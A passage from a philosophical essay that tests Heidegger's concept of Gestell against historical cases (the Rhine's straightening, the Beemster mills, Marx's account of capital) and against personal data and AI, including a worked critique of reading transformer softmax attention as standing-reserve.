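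A defender can reply that Heidegger uses "essence" to mean a way of revealing, so two things can share an essence without being equally bad. Heidegger wrote *das Selbe*, "the same", and in a 1951 lecture on Hölderlin he insisted that the same never coincides with *das Gleiche*, the merely equal or alike. In the third Bremen lecture, "The Danger", he also asks whether the people killed in the camps died at all, and answers that they perished, having become pieces of stock. This at least looks like horror at what somebody did to them.

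The defence answers the accusation that Heidegger put farming and genocide on one moral level. It does not answer Gordon's charge, because a vocabulary that sets moral comparison aside also leaves out the murderers. Heidegger's sentence is doubtful even as a claim about essence. Forced labour in the camps fits the definition of standing-reserve. But in the extermination camps the SS killed most people on arrival instead of keeping them available for any use, and the regime used trains and guards for this that it could have used in the war. Explaining why it killed them requires mentioning hatred of Jews, and the concept of Gestell does not include hatred of anyone. Historians' evidence about who gave the orders, and why, is therefore directly relevant to Heidegger's claim and counts against it.

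Heidegger's silence about agents was not neutral either. Gordon cites the Black Notebooks, in which Heidegger privately blamed Jews for helping to spread the "empty rationality" of the technological age. On that view, the Jewish victims embodied the same rationality that destroyed them.

Jacques Derrida also compared industrial farming with genocide, in a 1997 address at Cerisy. But he was talking about animals that suffer, while Heidegger's sentence mentions no animals and gives no one a reason to change how farms operate. Derrida treats industrial agriculture as a series of separate practices that each need attention, and he thinks compassion should guide how people treat animals. He warned his listeners not to abuse the figure of genocide, and he pointed out that farms, unlike the perpetrators of genocide, keep breeding those they kill. Some may still find the comparison offensive, but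 Derrida identifies a wrong and those who suffer it, so critics can argue with him about what animals feel and what breeders do.

### The Rhine before the power station

Heidegger presents modern technology as a break with earlier technology, while Feenberg sees continuous social change. Babich makes a good case for the break. A carpenter can use a bow saw without a sawhorse, or the sawhorse without the saw. A cordless drill depends on a power supply to recharge, even though it looks just as independent. New Yorkers discovered that their phones and laptops had the same dependence when the power failed after Hurricane Sandy. A car needs fuel stations, roads and parking garages, and planners redesigned whole city centres to provide them.

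The history of the Rhine fits Heidegger's account less neatly. Hölderlin wrote his hymn to the river in 1801. In 1817 engineers began to straighten the upper Rhine, following a plan by Johann Gottfried Tulla of Baden. By the time they finished in 1876, they had shortened the river between Basel and Worms by about 80 kilometres, nearly a quarter. They wanted to control floods, gain farmland and fix a border that moved whenever the river did. The first large power station on the Rhine, at Rheinfelden, opened in 1898, some eighty years after engineers began remaking the river.

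Heidegger might welcome these dates, since regulating and securing are his main marks of modern revealing and Tulla's channel has both. But then the change came before the power station, and his contrast between the power works and the hymn leaves out most of a century. If the mark is instead extracting and storing energy, Tulla's work belongs with the old wooden bridge, even though it cut off bends and drained marshes along a great length of the Rhine.

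Some older mills also fit Heidegger's account poorly. Medieval millers dammed streams and kept the water in ponds until they needed it. Heidegger describes a miller waiting for the wind, which fits some windmills but not those used to drain the Beemster, a lake north of Amsterdam. A group of investors, many of them merchants from the city, finished draining it in 1612 with more than forty windmills. They divided the lake bed into rectangular plots and expected a return on their money.

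Even Borgmann's main source on the older world complicates the contrast. George Sturt, the last in a line of English wheelwrights, wrote that a master of his timber knew what he had "already got in stock" and what customers would want in years to come. So craftsmen held stock too, but its pieces were not interchangeable. Sturt looked for a tree with the right curve for a particular part of a wagon, and he shaped each wagon to the soil and hills of a particular farm. He also described the change as he lived through it. During the First World War people felled trees at the wrong time of year, and the men in his own shop became machine "hands". Such testimony is about the best evidence there can be for a claim about revealing, because it records how timber looked to someone who worked with it before and after the change.

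The wind turbine is a good test of the distinction between old and new technology. Like the windmill, it turns only when the wind blows and stores no energy. But grid operators forecast its output and make up any shortfall from other plants, and people using the electricity cannot tell which plant supplied it. On Borgmann's account the turbine provides a commodity, although people who live nearby can easily see its machinery. It differs from a windmill because it belongs to a network, as Babich's argument would suggest, and networks grow gradually. The Beemster mills already worked in series, with one lifting water to the next. Historical evidence therefore favours a long change towards interchangeable units in ever larger systems over a single break.

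### Gestell or capital

A simpler explanation of this ordering, suggested by the example of the Beemster's investors, is that people treat things as stock because they can make money from them. Karl Marx described the pattern in *Capital* (1867). Someone who sells a coat to buy bread ends up with something to eat. A capitalist starts with money, buys materials and labour, and ends up with more money, which he has to invest again. Like Heidegger's chain of coal, steam, machines and tools, this process has no natural stopping point.

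Heidegger holds that Gestell is not a human scheme, and that no group of people can "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age". But Marx doesn't say that anyone planned capitalism either. His capitalist has to keep accumulating or lose out to competitors, whatever he would prefer. The absence of a planner is therefore no reason to prefer Heidegger's account to Marx's. In *The Capitalist Schema* (2014), the philosopher Christian Lotz argues on Marxist lines that money is what gives people access to a stable social world, a role close to the one Heidegger reserves for revealing.

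Feenberg accuses Heidegger of fetishism, Marx's word for mistaking a relation between people for a relation between things. On this view, Heidegger attributes to Gestell what employers, engineers and officials do. Thomson replies that Heidegger was no fatalist and hoped for a new beginning in history. This doesn't answer the charge of fetishism, because Heidegger could have had that hope and still be wrong about who is doing the ordering now. Thomson also grants that Heidegger's low opinion of democracy probably left no room for a democratic technology.

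Feenberg bases his positive case on the choices people make during design. His *Critical Constructivism* describes an approach that draws on Marxist theory, Heidegger and empirical studies of technology. One of his examples is the contest between text and graphics on early personal computers. Programmers were content with text, but graphics won once other people began to use the machines, and afterwards the winning design looked inevitable.

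Another of Feenberg's examples, AIDS patients, challenges Heidegger more directly, because Heidegger had cited the supply of patients for a clinic as a sign that people were becoming stock. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists got researchers and regulators to change how they ran drug trials and who could get experimental drugs. A follower of Heidegger can answer that the activists were demanding drugs sooner, and so more ordering. That may be true, but the activists also gained a say in what the clinic was for.

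The best evidence against the capitalist explanation comes from economies without capitalists. The Soviet state, for example, dammed the Dnieper for a power station that opened in 1932, and forced peasants into collective farms. Heidegger could take this as support, since he said in 1935 that Russia and America were metaphysically the same. Marxists can answer that Soviet planners had to match rival states in steel and arms, and so copied those states' methods. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation depend on rivalry between states as well as on profit.

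According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borgmann distinguishes selling a thing from moral commodification, his term for cutting it off from its context. Food sold at a farmers' market keeps its ties to a place and its growers, whereas a McDonald's burger has lost them. A hospital that gives patients free meals from a distant factory kitchen cuts those ties without selling anything, so the market cannot be the whole cause. A Marxist can fairly add that farmers' markets stay small because cheaper food undersells them.

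Neither Heidegger nor his case-by-case critics pay much attention to ownership or labour. *What things still don't do* criticises Verbeek for neglecting the material conditions in which people produce things. Plunkett finds Heidegger's discussion of technology limited on class and colonialism, among other matters. Heidegger lists uranium ore among the things under challenge, but he does not ask whose land it came from or who mined it.

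Comparisons between countries, or between private and public firms, could show how much of the ordering depends on ownership. Heidegger would still reply that profit can motivate people only if things already appear to them as stock. A Marxist would say that things come to appear as stock to people who have to sell to live. Historians could investigate whether this way of seeing things or the need to sell came first in a particular place, such as Amsterdam in the years before 1612. They could not test Heidegger's further claim that being itself sends the demand, because he never says what would have happened differently if it had not.

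## Data, computing and AI as standing-reserve

Heidegger gave information a place in his account of Gestell before most people had used a computer. In the 1953 lecture he remarks that physicists had stopped trying to picture what they study, but could not give up the requirement that nature report itself in some way they can calculate and stay orderable "as a system of information". He adds that causality seems to be shrinking into this kind of reporting, so that physicists no longer need to know what pushes what, as long as the readings arrive in a dependable order.

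Heidegger's remark was about atoms, but it describes the commercial use of data better. If an insurer finds that drivers who brake hard late at night make more claims, it can charge them more without knowing the reason. Nowell Smith notes in *The Ontotheologics of Personal 'Data'* that large-scale data analysis works by correlation, so the reason behind any single case does not matter if the predictions succeed often enough.

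Heidegger also commented on computers. Thomson's *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes a 1952 lecture in which Heidegger said that Western logic had ended up producing the "electronic brain" and that people were adapting their own nature to suit it. In a 1957 essay on the poet Johann Peter Hebel, he wrote of a "language machine" and suspected that people would go on thinking they were its masters while it came to manage how they use language. In 1966 he told *Der Spiegel* that cybernetics was taking the place of philosophy.

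Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, is the study of control through feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. Philosophers had once tried to say what all the sciences have in common, and cybernetics offered a single vocabulary for describing a thermostat, a nerve and a factory. Heidegger's answer that cybernetics takes the place of philosophy is therefore less flippant than it sounds, although he never explained how this was supposed to happen.

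Claudio Ciborra, an Italian scholar of information systems, was early to apply Gestell to business computing. In "From Tool to Gestell" (1998), he and Ole Hanseth discussed the networks, databases and standards that large firms share across their offices. Management writers treated this infrastructure as a tool that executives could align with their strategy. Ciborra and Hanseth argued that executives have much less control than these writers assumed, because each new system has to fit those already installed and staff work around whatever gets in their way. This agrees with Heidegger's view that nobody directs Gestell from outside. But a system that drifts from its plan is a poor example of the regulating and securing that he considered characteristic of modern technology.

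### Personal data as stock

Suppose a woman walks to work with a phone in her pocket. The phone records her route, a company combines it with other people's routes, and an advertiser pays to reach people who pass a certain shop. Heidegger's five steps, from unlocking to switching about, fit this case better than they fit the power station on the Rhine, because a company can store a record of a walk far more easily than a power station can store current.

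Standing-reserve consists of replaceable pieces, and personalised advertising sorts people more finely without making any of them irreplaceable. A person's record seems to differ from coal because it is valuable for being about that person. But the advertiser is paying for a position on several scales, such as age, income and distance from the shop, and anybody else with the same values would do.

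People also come to see themselves this way. Nowell Smith distinguishes improving oneself, an old ambition, from optimising oneself, which requires a number to raise or lower. Some health insurers, for example, offer lower premiums to customers whose app records 10,000 steps a day. He finds a similar change in the meaning of the word "personality". In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended privacy as a right to "inviolate personality", by which they meant the whole person. Psychologists later treated personality as a set of measurable traits, and people learned to describe themselves by their scores and then to behave accordingly.

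Nowell Smith deliberately uses Heidegger's concept of *ontotheology* here rather than standing-reserve, although this sounds like a description of people turning into standing-reserve. Ontotheology means explaining everything that exists by means of one supreme or fundamental thing, such as Plato's forms or the materialists' atoms. Nowell Smith proposes the bit, a single 1 or 0, as a third candidate because enthusiasts have applied it to genes, particles and personalities.

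Nowell Smith has two reasons for choosing ontotheology over Gestell. First, ontotheology also applies to the critics of data companies. When Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, protests that firms are invading an "inner sanctum", she treats the private individual as an absolute, much as her opponents treat data. Gestell would not expose this, because the complaint that people are becoming resources is close to Heidegger's own. Second, Nowell Smith wants to explain these ideas by what people have done in history, whereas Heidegger thinks of Gestell as a way in which being discloses itself.

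Both are good reasons for a historian of ideas, who can find ontotheology in what people write. They apply less to the phone company, which can sell data on somebody's route without believing that the world is made of bits. Nowell Smith observes that a firm seeking predictions may need no theory of the person. Standing-reserve describes that indifference well. Nowell Smith also holds that the most immediate threat is political, and points to racial profiling, where a system trained on past injustice repeats it without anyone asking what caused the pattern.

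Mejias and Couldry (2019), in *Datafication*, focus on politics and money and do not draw on Heidegger. They define datafication as turning human life into data and generating value from that data. A company first has to get people to do through an app what they used to do elsewhere, such as hailing a taxi. It then decides which parts of the activity to count, and uses the figures to sell things or to influence people. The company takes each of these steps for profit. Mejias and Couldry call the process data colonialism, because powerful firms, chiefly in the United States and China, appropriate social life much as empires appropriated land.

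Mejias and Couldry also object to calling data the new oil. Oil exists before anyone drills for it, but a record of somebody's life does not exist until someone chooses what to record, so the comparison hides the person choosing. Heidegger's vocabulary has the same weakness, because saying that people now show up as stock leaves out who treats them that way and who profits. Political economists can also suggest what might help. Mejias and Couldry think the trouble lies in how data is collected and by whom, so a law that gives people rights over their data ought to make a difference, and anyone can check whether it does.

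Their account explains most of what happens to the walker's route. It is less useful for explaining a runner who feels that an unrecorded run was wasted, even though her watch shares its data with nobody. Profit explains why a company sold her the watch, but not how running now appears to her, which Heidegger's term does describe.

### Thomson on getting the most for the least

Thomson thinks Gestell came before computers and AI and helped to bring them about. On his reading of Heidegger, modern philosophers from Descartes onwards separated a thinking subject from a world of objects for it to master. The subject then turned the same techniques on itself and became one more thing to manage, a development Heidegger first recognised in Nazi eugenics. Thomson calls the result "subjectivism squared". He finds its philosophical basis in Friedrich Nietzsche, for whom, as Heidegger reads him, everything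 is competing forces with no purpose except to keep competing. In daily life, people experience it as the drive to get the most for the least, which Thomson calls the "optimization imperative".

His best example is the student who has a chatbot write her essay. She is behaving rationally if education is a way of getting the best-paid job for the least work. The concept explains this view of education, which a complaint about chatbots would leave out. Software that detects machine-written essays might catch her, but it would not change that view.

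Thomson's history is less convincing. He describes the capitalist economy as an expression of the technological understanding of being, but he also says that Nietzsche arrived at his view partly by generalising from Darwin's biology and Adam Smith's economics. If so, the market came before the metaphysics, and a Marxist could accept most of the story but argue that the economy shaped the understanding of being.

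Thomson argues that language models have no world, meaning no first-person point of view from which anything matters. He expects neither extinction nor salvation from generative AI. He worries, as his teacher Hubert Dreyfus did, that people will become more like computers. He imagines readers in the near future ordering stories about themselves in the style of Cormac McCarthy. He guesses that such a story might someday be 70 per cent as good as McCarthy's own work, and that readers might learn to be content with it.

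Thomson calls the figure charitable, and he is sure that no such story will come close to McCarthy's. But the samples of machine writing he prints are by GPT-4, including a joke about a philosopher who wouldn't tip a waiter because he believed in "no-ethics". Later models are far more capable, so those samples are poor evidence of how well machines will write. Thomson also argues that a story made to order starts from what the reader already likes, whereas a book that somebody else chose to write may teach her to like something new. This would be true even if the machine wrote as well as McCarthy. But she could ask the machine for something outside her tastes, so the problem would lie in her requests.

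Thomson finds promise in the same idea that makes Gestell dangerous. Late in life Heidegger compared Gestell to the photographic negative of *Ereignis*, his name for an event in which people and things come into their own. A negative contains the whole picture with light and dark reversed. Someone who sees the world through Gestell thinks that nothing has a meaning of its own, so anything can serve any purpose. The reverse of this thought is that there is more to a thing than any purpose can use up. Thomson's example is Michelangelo, who found David in a particular block of marble.

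Thomson thinks people can use modern devices in this second spirit too, as they already do with microscopes and synthesizers. He includes ChatGPT when people use it to examine their own technological ambitions. This reading is more hopeful than Heidegger's talk of waiting for a god. But it makes the difference between the two spirits depend entirely on the user, so a company deciding how to build a chatbot would learn little from it.

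### Attention and softmax

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, looks for Gestell within AI systems themselves. His main example is the transformer, the neural network design behind language models.

A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, and adjusts each list based on the others, through a mechanism called attention. In "The river rose over its bank", the numbers for "bank" should reflect the word "river", which shows that "bank" means the land beside the water rather than a place to keep money. The network calculates three more lists for every word, called its query, key and value. It combines the query for "bank" with the key of each earlier word to get a score, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights.

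Softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. It raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total:

weight of word *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score of *j*) over all the words *j*

Suppose "bank" draws on only three words: "river", with a score of 2, "rose", with a score of 1, and "the", with a score of 0. Raising e to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

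Shakeri compares attention to challenging-forth, because the query requires relevance from each word by a fixed measure instead of letting related words present themselves. He compares softmax to the "publicness" of *das Man* ("the They"), Heidegger's name in *Being and Time* for the anonymous public whose opinions people take over as their own. In that public, he says, nothing counts unless everyone can compare it with everything else. Softmax likewise makes every weight relative, putting them all on a single scale where one can rise only if others fall.

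Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so raising all three scores by 10, to 12, 11 and 10, leaves the weights unchanged. The weights always add up to 1, so the weight on "river" can rise only if the combined weight on the other words falls.

This does not show that softmax has anything to do with Gestell. Physicists have used the same formula since the nineteenth century to calculate the share of molecules in a gas at each energy level, where public opinion plays no part. Engineers have also built transformers that replace softmax with a function called the sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight independently of the others. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then give about 0.88, 0.73 and 0.5, and none of these has to fall for another to rise. If softmax made a transformer a case of Gestell, replacing it should weaken the case. Shakeri could not accept that, because he holds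 that technical improvements never lead out of Gestell.

Shakeri's discussion of "temperature", a number that divides the scores before softmax is applied, has a similar problem. At a temperature of 2, the weight of "river" drops to 0.51, and at 0.5 it rises to 0.87. He sees the flattening at high temperatures as a levelling of all differences, and the sharpening at low ones as dogmatic idle talk. Because he finds fault with both, no setting could count as evidence against his view. He also puts temperature in the formula for attention, but the temperature that users set affects the choice of the next word.

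The example therefore illustrates Heidegger's idea but does not support it. Shakeri nearly concedes this when he calls his reading an interpretive mapping and not an identity, and when he agrees with Heidegger that machines have no world. Nothing can appear as stock to something without a world, so any standing-reserve here must be stock for people, and the evidence for it is in what people choose to do.

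Shakeri has better evidence of that kind. Suppose half of a clinic's patients arrive at about eight and the other half at about ten. A model trained to minimise the average squared error will predict nine, when nobody comes. Shakeri treats this as levelling, though he grants that engineers have methods for predicting two peaks instead. Developers also train chatbots on the combined preferences of many anonymous raters, which he plausibly connects with the average voice of "the They". Researchers who want a fair system often set a limit on some numerical gap between groups. In each case somebody has chosen a number to stand for what matters and can be asked why.

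Shakeri goes further and argues that AI systems fail because they lack care (*Sorge*), Heidegger's term for the way a person's own life matters to her. He says they can only pursue the goals they are given and cannot ask whether those goals are worth pursuing. One of his examples is a medical system that cuts costs by refusing expensive patients. But a present-day language model, asked whether a hospital should do this, will readily list the objections. Shakeri can reply that nothing is at stake for the model when it does so. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain what went wrong at the hospital, where somebody chose cost as the target.

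Shakeri recommends treating AI as equipment, like a hammer, with a person supplying the purpose and answering for the consequences. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it assumes the instrumental definition of technology, which Heidegger thought correct but inadequate.

### What would count as an exception

Thomson says that Gestell came before every device, and Shakeri says that no improvement in method escapes it. If both are right, no fact about how an AI system works could show that it is not a case of Gestell. But the same claim would then apply equally to a spreadsheet or a railway timetable, so we would learn nothing specific to AI from it.

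Shakeri tries to meet this difficulty by identifying what is new about AI. Anyone can read and dispute Newton's equation for force, but nobody wrote down the assumptions of a trained network, which are spread across billions of numbers. This does distinguish AI from the spreadsheet, but computer scientists worry about it without drawing on Heidegger, and it fits his account rather awkwardly. His engineers secure things in advance, whereas Thomson describes developers who found that GPT could write computer programs, though they had not set out to teach it to. A follower of Heidegger could answer that such surprises lead developers to test and control their models more closely. Evidence about what developers do could support or undermine that claim.

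An exception would also have to come from how people treat a system and what goes into it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, may offer one. It has built speech-recognition software for the Māori language from recordings of speakers. The software calculates as any other does, and its makers want it to make fewer mistakes. But Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and has refused to hand them over to outside technology companies. If the people who look after an elder's recorded voice still regard it as hers, and would turn down a good price for it, then it is not standing-reserve to them, whatever the software does with the sound. If calculation alone were enough to make the software Gestell, then "AI is a case of Gestell" would mean only that AI runs on calculation.
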